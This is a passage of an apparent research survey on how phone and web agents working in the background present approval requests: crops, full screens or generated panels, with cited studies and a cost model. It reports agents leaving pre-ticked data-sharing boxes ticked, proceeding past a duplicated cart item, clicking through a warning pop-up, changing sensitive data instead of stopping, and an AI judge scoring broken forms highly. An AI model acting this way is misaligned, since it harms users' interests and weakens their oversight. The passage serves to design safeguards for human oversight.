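The agent first has to realize that something is hidden. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chart the Invisible*, tested seven agents on 218 steps in 55 phone apps. They gave each agent a screenshot and a description of an element, and checked whether it chose the right next action. On average, the agents were right 90.1% of the time when the element was visible and 42.9% of the time when they had to swipe to reveal it. The 90.1% figure is less certain because it comes from only 26 steps, but the gap is large. In 83.7% of the failed swipe tasks, the agent tapped something visible instead of looking further. An agent with the same habit might crop the visible part of a form and present it to the user as the whole form.

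The agents also did better on vertical swipes, averaging 57.4%, than on horizontal ones, where they averaged only 25.3%. An agent may therefore be more likely to overlook a row of delivery dates that continues off the right side of the screen than a long list.

Hu and colleagues then trained Hagasu, a model that draws boxes around the scrollable regions in a screenshot. It raised the average completion rate on tasks that required this kind of exploration from 64.8% to 82.7%. Before asking for approval, an agent could use a similar model to find scrollable regions, then scroll through them or add a note such as "This list may continue below". However, Hagasu found only 78.5% of the scrollable regions in its test screenshots, and it doesn't detect closed menus.

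### Still images and live crops

Software that shows live pieces of windows is much older than GUI agents. *WinCuts* (Tan, Meyers and Czerwinski, 2004) described a Microsoft Research prototype that let people select part of a window and get a live copy of it in a separate window. In one example, an email program rebuilt from such pieces took up less than a third of its original space. People could also send a piece to another computer, where it kept updating but nobody could click on its contents. A user watching a live crop of an agent's screen would see something very similar.

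Tan and colleagues made the source window draw itself in full off-screen, so that WinCuts could copy parts that other windows covered. An agent that works in the background needs the same ability. They also ran into problems that anyone building a live crop has to deal with. WinCuts copied a fixed rectangle, so if someone scrolled the original window, the copy showed different content. Pop-up menus opened over the original and might not appear in the copy. Each copy refreshed only once a second.

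Microsoft's *Crop And Lock* documents a current Windows utility with a similar purpose. The utility offers a live thumbnail, a frozen screenshot or a cropped window that people can operate directly. Microsoft warns that the cropped window has many compatibility problems, including with its own Notepad and OneNote. The thumbnail and the screenshot work with more apps, and either would be enough for a request where the user only needs to look.

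Newer tools attach the crop to an element instead of a rectangle. *Better tab sharing with Region Capture* (Beaufort, 2022) describes a Chrome feature that lets a live crop follow an element as the page scrolls, changes size or zooms. The crop still includes anything drawn on top of the element, such as a drop-down list. *Capture a video stream from any element* (Beaufort) describes a later feature that removes whatever covers the element. This is useful in a video call, where the covering item might be a private chat notification, but it could do harm in an approval request. If a shop displays "This item can't be returned" in a box over the checkout form, the user needs to see that box. Chrome's developers designed both features mainly for web pages that capture their own tab, so an agent couldn't simply turn them on for another company's website.

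A live crop can change just as the user presses Approve, while a still image gives the agent a fixed record of what the user saw. The agent can sensibly combine the two by showing a still image, watching the app for changes, and replacing the request if something important changes.

### When the screen changes before the user answers

A capture can be wrong if the agent takes it in the middle of an animation or before a price has loaded. Xie and colleagues had a similar problem with their video tutorials, so their system searched the frames around each action for stable moments, when the change from one frame to the next dropped below a threshold. An agent can likewise wait for the screen to settle before capturing it. Brief pop-up messages, however, may vanish before the agent looks. *AOHP* stores them in a buffer so that the agent can still read them, and the agent could then quote them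 in its request.

When the agent rechecks the app just before it acts, comparing the old and new screenshots pixel by pixel would cause too many false alarms, because clocks and advertisements change constantly. Yuan and colleagues separated such changes from the effects of their test clicks by recording each page while it was idle and ignoring the parts that changed by themselves. An agent could do the same, or it could compare only the items that the user needed to check.

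Suppose the phone's owner takes five minutes to approve the reply, and Dana writes in the meantime, "It's moved to Friday. Can you come then?" The draft and the recipients haven't changed, but the reply no longer makes sense, so the agent has to compare the latest messages too. If Dana has only added a thumbs-up to an old message, the agent can probably go ahead, but if she has asked a new question, it should ask for approval again. New content can also move the Send button, so the agent should find the button again instead of tapping the old coordinates. Even then, the screen could change in the short gap between the last check and the tap.

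*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system built around comparisons of this kind. For each task, TaskVM tracks the values the user wants, the facts that must stay the same and what the apps currently show. When someone else, such as a colleague editing a shared document, changes a value during the task, TaskVM marks the conflict and invites the user to resolve it. A separate checker, which has no access to the acting agent's reasoning, examines new screenshots before the system treats a task as complete. In an automated test on 36 tasks, TaskVM met the users' conditions more reliably than ordinary agents but used more computation.

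## Systems that choose between a region, the full screen and a generated panel

*AgentLens* (2026) presents a phone agent that works in the background and chooses what to show each time it needs the user. It can display the app's full screen (Full UI), a region of it (Partial UI) or a generated panel (GenUI) over whatever is on the phone's screen.

Most earlier phone agents worked entirely in the foreground or entirely in the background. The AgentLens researchers ran several rounds of formative studies and found that users preferred a mixture, with the agent working in the background and showing them something when it needed them. The most effective form of display depended on the task.

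One form might not suit every task. A crop of the conversation with its header may well be enough for deciding whether to approve the reply to Dana. But if the phone's owner asks for the cheapest ride across three taxi apps, no single screen shows all three prices, and a panel could list them together.

### Running an app on a virtual display

AgentLens works in the background on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in the phone's memory. The operating system opens the messaging app there, and the app draws its conversation and reply box as usual. The agent reads the image and sends its taps to the virtual display, while the physical screen still shows the owner's recipe.

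When the agent reaches the Send button, the app has already drawn everything needed for a full-screen image or a crop. The agent can show either one over the recipe the owner has open, so the owner can answer the request without switching apps. A generated panel takes more work because the agent has to create its contents.

The operating-system design *AOHP* also uses virtual displays, mainly so that agents can run slow or independent jobs in parallel. In a test on 30 tasks in real apps, the agent OpenClaw averaged 75.56% completion on AOHP and 54.44% on standard Android, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. On the tasks it fully completed on both systems, it was 44.21% faster on AOHP. These gains can't be attributed to virtual displays alone, because AOHP also gives agents simplified descriptions of each screen and lets them use some services without opening their screens.

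Those direct routes affect what an agent can show. If an agent adds a television to a shopping cart by sending a command to the shop's software, it may never open the cart page, so it has no image of the page to crop. It can describe the purchase in text or draw a panel. A developer who wants the user to see the shop's own page would have to make the agent open that page before asking for approval, even though the agent doesn't otherwise need it.

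### How AgentLens communicates with the user

*AgentLens* adds adaptive communication actions to a standard phone agent. The agent can show something to the user as one of its actions, alongside tapping, swiping and typing, and the form of the display can change from one request to the next.

An agent can choose the wrong communication action, just as it can tap the wrong button. It might show a small crop when the user needs the whole conversation, or draw a panel when the app's own screen would have been clearer. The same system also did the work the user is about to check, so a mistake in that work can affect what it shows. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes there is only one Dana has no reason to include the header.

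Choosing a good display for each request doesn't help users between requests. In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit AgentLens with interrupting people only when necessary, but ask how users can return to a task when the agent hasn't prompted them. For example, the phone's owner might want to check the reply's progress, or might remember a minute after approving it that Dana has changed her number.

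Jin and colleagues built a desktop prototype called Orvlet to illustrate one approach. Each task appears at the edge of the screen as a small pill with a label, a status and a main action. The pill fades after three seconds without activity, and hovering over it opens a card with more information and controls. If the agent needs an answer, its question appears at the edge of the screen and stays there until the user reads or dismisses it. The question remains attached to its task, so a user who returns later can tell what it refers to. They demonstrate Orvlet with tasks such as playing music and comparing share prices, where a mistake would do little harm.

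### What the AgentLens study measured

In a controlled study, 18 of 21 participants (85.7%) preferred AgentLens. With such a small sample, the share in a wider population could plausibly be from about 64% to 97%. AgentLens also had the best usability score of the systems compared, 1.94 on the Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire (PSSUQ), which runs from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Participants' intention to adopt AgentLens scored 6.43 out of 7, where higher is better.

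These are good results for a prototype, and they support the idea that people like an agent that stays out of the way and shows them something when it needs their input. However, participants were judging AgentLens as a whole, so someone who mainly liked that they could keep using the phone would count in its favor, whatever they thought of the choice between a crop and a panel.

The results also measure preference and usability, not whether users caught wrong actions. A participant could approve a message to the wrong Dana and still rate the overlay as pleasant and quick. To measure whether users catch errors, researchers have to include wrong actions and count how many people refuse them.

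Yang and colleagues had 37 people use both a conversational interface and TaskVM, which compares what the user wants with what the apps show. They replayed the agent's work so that its outcomes were the same in both. Participants trusted the agent more with TaskVM and felt more able to recover from problems. Since the agent performed the same with both, the interface alone raised their trust. Greater trust is welcome if people were too suspicious before, but it could do harm if the agent is often wrong.

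### Morae's panels for choosing between options

Morae, the browser agent for blind and low-vision people, draws a panel when it reaches a choice that the user's instruction doesn't settle. Recognizing such a choice is the difficult part. At each step, Morae has an AI model write clarification questions to itself and try to answer them from the instruction, the current page and the actions so far. If the user asks for the cheapest sparkling water, one question might be which flavor to buy. Morae pauses to ask the user only when the model can't answer an important question.

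In the sparkling water example from Peng and colleagues, Morae's panel shows how the equally priced products differ and lets the user pick one. This is particularly useful with a screen reader, which reads a page aloud as one long sequence and can make comparing products in a crowded grid slow and confusing. A panel with three products and two facts about each takes much less time to hear.

Morae also lets users check the result after a task is done. This matters because participants in the researchers' field study had trouble following what their agent was doing and looked for extra ways to detect mistakes. But this check comes too late if the user can't undo an action.

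Peng and colleagues tested how well the agent recognized choices on 256 tasks across eight types of interface. Morae was better at pausing when needed, and completed more tasks, than OpenAI's Operator and several simpler methods, including one that just prompted the model directly. This is evidence about when to pause, but an agent could pause at the right moment and still present an incomplete list of options.

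That could easily happen on a shopping site, because Hu and colleagues found that agents often overlook content they have to scroll to reach. If the agent has read only the top of the results page, its panel might show three waters when the shop sells eight at the same price. A crop of the same area would also leave out products, but a sighted user might notice one cut off at the bottom edge and realize there were more. A user looking at the panel would have no such clue unless the agent added a note, such as "3 of 8 results".

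### GENUI-Harness's forms for missing details

A panel can also replace a series of questions. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) presents GENUI-Harness, which splits the work between two agents. One looks things up and acts, and the other writes the code for a form.

If a traveler asks to move a flight without giving a new date, for example, the first agent starts by finding the booking and the possible replacements. At this stage, it can use only tools that read information, so it can't change anything by accident. The second agent then sorts the details of the request. The booking records already contain some of them, such as who is traveling. Others have a known set of possible answers, such as the flights with free seats. Only the traveler can supply the rest.

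The second agent builds the form from these groups. It shows settled details as background information or in prefilled fields and gives each open detail a suitable control, such as a list of flights or an empty text box. The traveler fills in the form and submits it once. The first agent then checks the selections, looks up anything still missing and changes the booking.

The researchers tested this on UI-TAU Bench, a benchmark built on ten databases of flights, hotels and shopping. They removed some details from complete requests and checked whether each system could recover them and leave the database in exactly the right state. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained to work in GENUI-Harness, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 58.00% of 300 tasks, up from a baseline of 9.33%. Claude Opus 5, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored 46.67%.

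Most of the small model's improvement probably came from its training. Across models, GENUI-Harness scored on average 4.48 percentage points higher than smolagents, another framework for running agents, and did better with eight of the nine models tested on both. Success in one of three attempts is also a generous standard for a traveler, who has only one booking to change.

In a survey comparing ways to communicate with an agent, the forms cut the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. This matters for background work because with every extra question, the agent may have to wait for someone who is busy.

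However, the benchmark simulated users with software that operated each form according to a fixed goal and didn't skim it or press Submit out of habit. The values in the forms also came from database records, while a GUI agent would have to read many of them from the screen and could misread some.

GENUI-Harness shows settled details in a way that lets users concentrate on what is still open, which makes sense for gathering information. But in an approval request, if the agent has settled on the wrong passenger, the mistake is in the part of the form that the user is least likely to read. It would be safer for the request to mark which values the user gave, which came from the app and which the agent inferred.

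*When Interfaces Speak* also describes a problem with training an agent to write forms. Using each form to see whether the task succeeds takes a lot of computing, so developers may ask an AI judge to score the form instead. The judge can give a high score to a form that looks right but has no way to submit what the user wants. The researchers compared the judge's scores with the outcomes of complete tasks and revised the scoring rules where the two disagreed. A panel for the reply to Dana could have the same fault if it showed two well-written drafts but offered no way to reject both.

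### DuetUI's interface changes with the user's edits

People often work out what they want only after they see a first version. For *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people aged 20 to 27 to design their ideal interfaces for planning a trip and moving to a new city. Participants had a chatbot, a tool that turned descriptions into working mockups, a notepad and a drawing canvas. All 12 started with a basic goal and refined it in stages. "After I see something, I might have different ideas," one said. Eleven struggled because they couldn't tell what the AI could understand. Participants also left out things they took for granted. One wanted to bookmark posts and assumed that any system that let them add a bookmark would also let them remove it.

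The researchers then built DuetUI, in which the agent and the user develop the interface together. The agent divides a goal into smaller tasks and creates an interface for them. When the user changes the interface, the agent takes the change as a sign of what they want and uses it to decide what to generate next. In a study with 24 people, DuetUI improved work efficiency and interface usability compared with a baseline system.

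Planning a trip takes far longer than approving a message, so these results apply to approval requests only indirectly. Still, the phone's owner may see "Sorry, I can't make Thursday" and realize it would be kinder to suggest another day. An editable panel lets them make that change before approving.

Treating edits as guidance becomes risky when the next step is hard to undo. If a user changes the date of a hotel booking in a panel, they have told the agent which night they want, but they haven't agreed to the price of that night. The agent should enter the new date on the hotel's site, read the new total and ask again. TaskVM's panel helps by showing the value the user wants next to the value the app currently displays. The two stay different until the system checks the screen again and confirms the change.

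Panels that update themselves can create a similar problem. Jin and colleagues argue that a control should keep its meaning while the agent works, and that the interface should show when an action is no longer available instead of silently giving the control a new effect. In the hotel example, a button that approves a €90 booking should not change to approve a €110 booking as the user reaches for it. They also want the interface to show when the agent can't establish the current state. A panel might show that the agent last saw the price four minutes ago and can't reload the page.

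Jin and colleagues acknowledge a tradeoff in compact panels. A panel with only the most common controls can hide a rare decision that the user needs to make, but every extra option makes a brief visit longer.

### A crop and a panel as evidence

To show a crop, the agent only has to choose an area of the screen, but to generate a panel it also has to read the values, work out what each one means, decide which to include and write them in a new layout. An error in any of these extra steps can appear in the panel as a neat line of text that looks as trustworthy as the rest.

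| The agent's mistake | What a crop shows | What a panel shows |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a conversation with the wrong Dana | The wrong surname or photograph, if the crop includes the header | "To: Dana" |
| Reading €1,290 as €129 | €1,290 | €129 |
| Taking a deposit for the full price | The word "deposit", if it is close to the figure | The deposit, labeled "Total" |
| Missing a no-returns notice further down the page | Nothing about returns | Nothing about returns |

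In the first three cases, users can see the agent's mistake in the crop, but the panel only reproduces it. Yang and colleagues describe a similar weakness at the end of a task, when users can't verify what has changed if the agent's own report is the only evidence. In the last case, the crop is no better than the panel, because the agent hadn't identified the notice as important and so had no reason to include it.

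A crop is good evidence only if the user can be sure it comes from the real screen. Many AI models can write code for an interface that looks like a familiar app, and some can generate images, so it is safer for ordinary software to capture the screen and for the model to supply only the crop's coordinates. That software can also add the app's name and the time of the capture in a border that the model can't change. Generated panels shouldn't imitate the app's design, since users might mistake them for the real screen.

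Even a genuine crop proves only what the app displayed. A crop of a fraudulent shop's checkout page will reproduce the false company name. The evidence of fraud may be in the browser's address bar or on another site.

Panels are most useful when the facts are spread over several places. Yang and colleagues give the example of postponing a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement both have to change, a booked flight must stay as it is, and a colleague may meanwhile ask for a different date. With crops, the user would have to compare dates across three pictures with different layouts. A panel can list the old and new dates together, with the flight marked as unchanged.

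A panel can also include facts that no app displays. TaskVM divides actions into those the user can reverse, those a further action can compensate for, and those that can't be undone. Before a user rolls back a task, it shows which steps it would restore and flags the effects it can't repair automatically.

Combining facts from different places requires judgment, which can introduce errors. *AOHP* describes a generated shopping screen that collects products from several shops, puts their details into a common format and applies the user's preferences for size and budget. If one shop's price includes delivery and another's doesn't, a simple list of prices will mislead the user even though every figure is correct. AOHP's presentation policy determines which intermediate results the user sees and which stay with the agent. The user must explicitly confirm a purchase, but the policy affects how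 much they know about the other products by then.

TaskVM places its panel beside the live app window and links each value to visible evidence, so the user depends less on the agent's account. AI models still read those values from screenshots and can misread them, but the user can check the panel against the window. A phone is too small to show both at a useful size, but it could let the user tap a value in the panel to open the crop it came from. The person buying something for "€129" could then quickly see that the shop's page shows €1,290.

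Orvlet takes a lighter approach. Its card comparing two companies' share prices shows the data source, and its card for a software project's star count has a source and a refresh button. Users who doubt a figure know where to check it, but they still have to look it up themselves, and someone approving a purchase from a notification may not bother.

Developers can also prevent some errors by having ordinary code, instead of the model, copy values from the accessibility tree into the panel. The amount would then match the app's text exactly, but the model would still choose the label and could label the deposit as the total.

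Software other than the agent can also draw the panel. AOHP keeps private values such as payment cards and home addresses in a protected store and gives the agent placeholders for them. Trusted parts of the operating system handle approvals and track where the values go. If a shop needs the user's address, the approval request can show the address's source, its destination, the purpose of sharing it and what will happen as a result. The operating system has its own record of the source and destination, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent for those, but the stated purpose presumably still comes from the agent.

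A crop is an image, so a blind user with a screen reader may have to rely on a written description of it. If the agent writes that description, the crop loses its main advantage over a panel. The closest equivalent to a crop is the region's text, taken from the accessibility tree in its original order. An agent could offer this text with a panel like Morae's, so that the user hears the panel's short version first and can then check the app's own words.

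The panel also has to work with a screen reader. When the GENUI-Harness team selected examples for training, they kept only forms that produced a valid ARIA snapshot, a structured text description of the controls on a web page. This is a sensible minimum, because controls missing from the snapshot are likely to be missing for a screen reader too. Finding out whether a blind person could use the form comfortably would still take tests like those Peng and colleagues ran with Morae.

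An agent that offers the app's own words also has to keep all of them. The agent in Peng and colleagues' field study worked from screenshots and a simplified copy of each web page. The copy left out elements that users can't interact with, which saves space and helps the agent find the right button. But a line such as "Final sale, no returns" is often text that users can't click, so the agent should take the text it offers them from the original page.

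## When a region is enough and when the full screen is needed

A region is enough when one container on the screen holds every checklist item the decision depends on. The user needs the full screen when those items are scattered, when they have to compare items or judge a layout, when an unexpected warning appears, or when the agent can't tell what matters. The best display therefore varies by request, as *AgentLens* also found. For a few decisions, neither a region nor the full screen works, and the agent has to combine several crops, write a summary or hand over the screen.

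| Decision | What to show | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a reply to one person | The name, the latest messages and the draft | One conversation holds all three |
| Changing one setting | The setting and the heading above it | The heading identifies the app or account |
| Saving one section of a form | That section and its Save button | The button changes nothing else |
| Placing an order | The full checkout page | The address, total and extras are in different places |
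| Choosing a photo, product or seat | The full screen with the grid, list or map | The user has to compare |
| Continuing past an unexpected warning | The full screen | The warning may concern something behind it |
| Booking a trip over several pages | A summary or several crops | No single screen holds every choice |
| Entering a password | The live app, with the user in control | The agent shouldn't handle the password |

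### Decisions that fit in one region

A good crop covers everything the button will change. Suppose an account page has separate sections for the user's name, address and phone number, each with its own Save button. If the agent has edited the address, a crop of that section is enough. But if one Save button at the bottom submits the whole page, the user needs to see every section, because the agent may have changed the phone number by accident. Web developers often group the fields that a button submits in a single form element, so the agent can move up the element tree from the button and crop to that form.

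For a single setting, the crop needs to include the heading as well as the switch, because a row that reads "Location: Always" doesn't show which app will get the user's location.

Google's Gemini app can operate other apps in the background on some Pixel and Samsung phones. According to *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a communication, such as a message to a driver, or changes a detail, such as a delivery address. A region is usually enough to show the message, but the address change may need the full screen because it could raise the delivery fee or lengthen the wait, and the app may not show the fee and wait time near the address.

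Sometimes the user needs information that isn't on the screen. Kahlon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "send this doc to Alex". A crop of the finished email would show Alex's address and the name of the attached file, but if there are two versions of the document, the user may have to open the attachment to tell which one the agent chose.

### A checkout form with a pre-ticked box

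If the user needs to check only two things that are far apart on the screen, such as a draft and an account picture, two crops can cover them. A checkout page has more details to check, and the agent may not know which ones the user cares about.

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes and have them delivered to the office. The checkout page shows the address on the left and the order summary on the right, with one pair of shoes at €80. A ticked box below the summary is labeled "Join Fast Club. Free for 30 days, then €6.99 a month."

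The agent has just typed the office address, so it crops the screen to the address section and asks, "Place the order for delivery to this address?" The name, street and postcode are all correct, and the user approves. But a ticked box outside the crop also signs them up for Fast Club. They would have unticked it if they had seen the full page, so the crop was insufficient because it left out part of what they were approving.

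An agent may well have read a box that it leaves ticked. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. One site had a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's information. The agents running on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, two of the six tested, noticed the box and left it ticked. One of them reasoned that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one." On another site, which slipped an extra item into the cart, the Claude agent noticed the duplicate but went on to the checkout.

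These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more careful. But an agent that crops the screen around its own changes will leave out pre-ticked boxes for much the same reason, since it never had to touch them. People can catch such a box when they can see it. When participants supervised a recording of OpenAI's Operator on the site with the ticked box, 80% avoided the default.

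Developers can reduce the risk with a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Before the agent asks for approval, ordinary code can find every ticked box, selected option and price on the checkout page and test whether the crop contains them all. If it doesn't, the agent shows the full page, including any parts below the visible screen.

### Comparisons and layouts

When several items fit an instruction, as with the plant photos, the user needs to see the whole grid, which often fills most of the screen anyway.

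Users may not compare the items even when the web page is in view. In the study by Tang and colleagues, participants could see the page while supervising the agent, but four admitted they had looked only at the item it selected, and two others had inspected only the tab it opened. Another participant said of the products the agent hadn't clicked, "I did not even see other ones." One person accepted the agent's choice of trash bags and realized only on returning to the site that the bags might be too small.

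An outline around the agent's choice could make this worse by drawing the eye to a single item. When the options differ in ways the user may care about, it might be better to show them before the agent picks one. People seem to want this too. In an Apple user study described by the news site 9to5Mac, participants told the agent to pause and ask when choices were ambiguous. They were uncomfortable when it wasn't open about a choice, especially one that could lead to the wrong product.

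Some decisions depend on where things are relative to each other. If an agent selects seat 14C on a plane for a parent whose child is in 14D, a crop of the selected seat doesn't show the aisle between them. A ride-booking app may place the pickup pin on the wrong side of a large station. A tight crop around the pin could look fine, but a wider view would show the tracks between the pin and the exit the passenger plans to use.

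### Unexpected warnings

An agent focused on its task can miss a warning. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes an agent that had to click a shopping filter labeled "Returns Accepted". A pop-up asking whether to reset the search filters was blocking the screen, but the agent reasoned only about the filter and clicked where it expected to find it. ConflictGuard, the method the paper introduces, detected that the pop-up was in the way and stopped.

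If the first agent had asked for approval with a crop around the filter, the user might have seen only a corner of the pop-up. A crop of the pop-up alone would be better, but it can still leave out what the warning is about. For example, a banking app might warn that the payee's name doesn't match the account number. The user needs to see the name, number and amount on the screen behind the warning to decide whether the agent mistyped something or the payment is fraudulent.

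The agent also has to recognize when something is unusual. *VeriOS* (2025) presents an agent that judges whether each screen is normal or untrustworthy before it acts. It proceeds on its own when the screen is normal, but must ask the user when the screen is untrustworthy, for example because the environment has changed unexpectedly. Developers could use the same judgment to choose what to display, showing a region when a normal screen needs approval and the full screen when it is untrustworthy.

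After the user answers, VeriOS has to act and can't ask again at that step. This prevents repeated questions, but the first request has to contain enough information. If a small crop leads the user to give the wrong answer, the agent can't show them more of the screen before it acts.

### When the agent is unsure

The full screen is also a sensible default when the agent doesn't know which parts matter. For example, the app may be unfamiliar, there may be no accessibility tree, or two sections could both contain the final price. A crop would hide the agent's uncertainty, while the full screen lets users look for themselves.

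If the agent works on a desktop screen and the user is on a phone, the agent can show the full screen and, below it, crops of all the regions likely to be relevant, enlarged enough to read.

An agent can be confident and wrong, like the one that clicked through the pop-up without any sign of doubt. Developers shouldn't rely only on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. They could also require the full screen for certain actions, such as the first purchase in any new app.

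### Decisions spread over several screens

A flight booking may ask for the number of passengers, the date and the baggage on three separate pages. When the agent reaches the payment page, the full screen may show only the total and a card number. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a system that lets a phone's assistant use up to six apps in one session, so the relevant facts may even be spread across apps.

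The agent could offer a recording of everything it did, but recordings take a long time to check. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six employees of a large company each examined three tasks that a web agent had failed. They had screen recordings and a written list of the agent's steps, and they knew that something had gone wrong. They still spent about 15 minutes finding the problems, and frequently paused and replayed the recordings.

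Many of the mistakes were small but serious, such as failing to apply filters or set all the required options. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent pressed the "+" button for children when it needed to add adults to a hotel search. In another, an agent selected a round trip when the user had asked for a one-way flight. Each mistake would be obvious in a crop of the right part of the right page, which would show "2 children" or "Round trip".

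The ReUseIt system runs a task several times and uses the failures to work out what to check before and after important steps. For example, after the agent types a date, the system might check that the field shows exactly that date. An AI model makes each check from a screenshot, with a yes or no result. If the check fails, the agent can retry the step up to three times before it explains to the user where and why it got stuck. On 15 kinds of web task, this raised the average success rate from 24.2% to 70.1%.

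An agent could choose the crops for its approval request from the same moments. For the flight, it might show the passenger count, trip type, date and baggage choice in order, followed by the total. If the airline has a review page that repeats all of these, the agent can show that page instead, so the user sees what the airline has recorded. With more than four or five crops, a written summary that links each fact to its screenshot is probably easier to use.

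Sometimes there is no useful screen to show yet. In a sample of 100 interactions from AndroidInteraction, Kahlon and colleagues found that 20% came before the agent had taken any action. If a user says "Book me a train to Brighton" without giving a date, the agent can ask for the date in words.

### Passwords and other private entries

When an app asks for a password, a screenshot gives the user almost nothing to judge, because the field usually shows only dots. The agent would also have to know the password to type it, so it is better for the user to take over and type it directly into the app.

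Google says Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control when a step involves entering information such as passwords or payment details, signing in, creating an account or finalizing a transaction. It tells users not to type information like passwords or payment details into the chat. OpenAI used a similar handover for logins in ChatGPT agent.

Handovers also suit content that the user must accept personally. Google suggests them for confirming transactions and for "contents that require acknowledgements". Terms of service are an example, since they are often too long for one screenshot and they bind the user.

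Payments don't always require a handover. Steele reports that ChatGPT Wallet substitutes a payment token for the user's card details, so an agent can pay without the card number. The user still has to approve the purchase but doesn't have to type anything secret. This is more convenient, but it brings back the problem of what to show, because the user may no longer visit the shop's checkout page.

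This works only if the agent can recognize sensitive screens. *GUI agent* (Nayak, Nazeer et al., 2026) describes a way to find training examples. A language model starts with one demonstrated task in an app and generates others. The system discards those that are too similar to earlier ones, and a separate agent tries the rest on a simulated Android phone. The researchers reward the model for finding new tasks, especially those that lead to sensitive screens.

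Over three rounds of training, the model stopped producing new tasks after generating 160, 100 and 70 of them. The researchers take this as evidence that it was covering more of the possible tasks. They didn't test whether an agent trained on the results would hand over at the right time. One example illustrates the need for such training, because the agent trying the tasks changed sensitive data instead of stopping.

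Agents can also hand control to the user too often. Google says Gemini may mistakenly ask the user to take over a step it could normally do. If an agent hands over every screen that contains a name or address, the user does much of the work.

### Whether the full screen is worth the extra time

The full screen usually takes longer to check than a crop. Whether it is worth the time depends on how many more mistakes the user catches and how much those mistakes cost. A simple comparison needs these quantities:

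- q is the probability that the agent's action is wrong.
- L is the loss if the user approves a wrong action, measured in seconds of the user's time.
- dR and dF are the probabilities that the user catches a wrong action with the region and with the full screen.
- tR and tF are the times needed to view the region and the full screen, in seconds.

The average cost of each display is the viewing time plus the expected loss from mistakes that the user misses:

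cost of the region = tR + q(1 − dR)L

cost of the full screen = tF + q(1 − dF)L

The full screen costs less when:

q(dF − dR)L > tF − tR

The left side is the average loss that the full screen prevents, and the right side is the extra viewing time.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the agent's actions are wrong, users catch 80% of the mistakes they can see, and the full screen takes 10 seconds longer. If three quarters of the mistakes would be visible in the crop, dR = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 and dF = 0.8. The full screen is then worth showing if the loss is more than 10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 1,000 seconds, or about €5.60 for someone who values their time at €20 an hour. A mistaken purchase could easily cost more than that, but a clumsy sentence in a reply to a friend usually wouldn't.

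At the checkout, the crop of the address shows far fewer of the likely mistakes. If it reveals only one in eight, dR falls to 0.1, and the full screen is the better choice once the loss exceeds about 286 seconds, or €1.60. One paid month of Fast Club costs more than four times that.

The full screen contains everything in the crop, but users may still catch fewer mistakes on it because clutter or tiny text can make them harder to notice. If users caught only 50% of the visible mistakes on a crowded screen, dF would be 0.5, below the 0.6 for the first crop. The region would then be the better choice at any stake, because users would spend longer on the full screen and catch fewer mistakes. For a large payment, neither view might be good enough, and the agent would do better to enlarge the important parts or ask the user to open the app on a bigger display.

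The threshold also rises as agents make fewer mistakes. If only 1% of actions are wrong, the full screen is worth 10 more seconds only if the loss in the first example exceeds 5,000 seconds, or about €28. More reliable agents can therefore use small crops for a wider range of everyday actions, though not for expensive ones.

This comparison ignores false alarms, in which the user refuses a correct action. A crowded screen might cause more of them, for example if an unrelated notice worries the user. If the full screen led users to refuse an additional 2% of correct actions, and each refusal wasted a minute, the 1,000-second threshold would rise to about 1,114 seconds. False alarms would matter much more if a refusal meant losing a hotel room or missing a deadline.

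### Showing the region first

An agent can also show a region first and let the user open the full screen with one tap if something looks odd. For most requests, the user spends only a few seconds on the region.

Google has built the expansion part of this design for Gemini, although it starts with text instead of a crop. Users can follow a task through notifications or a "live view" and switch to manual control at any point (Android Developers Blog, 2026). In an example from 9to5Google, the user asks Gemini to book a ride and gets a notification that it is working on the task. Tapping "View progress" opens a smaller view of the app, with a short description such as "Setting the pickup time" and buttons to stop the task or take control. To finish a purchase, the user has to open the app and press the order button themselves, so they see the app's own screen before paying even if they don't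 suspect a problem.

Optional expansion works only if users suspect that something is missing and tap to see the rest. In the Fast Club example, the address is correct, the question is clear and nothing in the crop hints at a subscription, so the users who most need to see the full page have little reason to open it.

With the checkout values of 0.1 for dR and 0.8 for dF, suppose a mistake wastes 2,000 seconds. Not counting the time to view the crop, showing only the region loses an average of 90 seconds per request, nearly all of it from rare mistakes. Showing the full screen loses an average of 30 seconds, including the extra 10 seconds of viewing. If users expand the region in one request out of five, regardless of whether anything is wrong, the average is still 78 seconds. Letting users expand the region can improve on both displays only if they do so far more often when there is a mistake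 to find.

A note listing what the crop leaves out could help the user. For example, below a cropped address, the agent might add "Not shown: order total, 1 ticked box". Ordinary code can produce the note from the page's structure, so it would include the box even if the model had classed it as unimportant. Tang and colleagues propose something similar, with overlays that show which sections the agent read, which options it considered and which pre-ticked boxes it flagged or overlooked. A small picture of the full page, with the cropped area outlined, would also show the user how much they haven't seen.

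If the code can identify the ticked box, though, the agent might as well show it in a second crop. The user can then read "Free for 30 days, then €6.99 a month" instead of having to find out what "1 ticked box" refers to. Optional expansion makes most sense when the agent has already shown everything on the checklist and some users may still want to check the rest of the screen. For a checkout page, or any screen the agent doesn't understand, the full view should open automatically.

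The expanded view also has to work. OpenAI warns that the final screenshot from its cloud browser can occasionally appear blank even when a task has succeeded. If this happened during an approval request, a suspicious user who tapped to expand the view would have nothing to check, so the agent should capture the screen again before it accepts an approval.

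## What approval requests cost in attention and privacy

An approval request interrupts whatever the user was doing and takes time to review. If requests come often, the user may start approving them out of habit. A screenshot in the request can also reveal private information to anyone who happens to see it.

### How often an agent should stop

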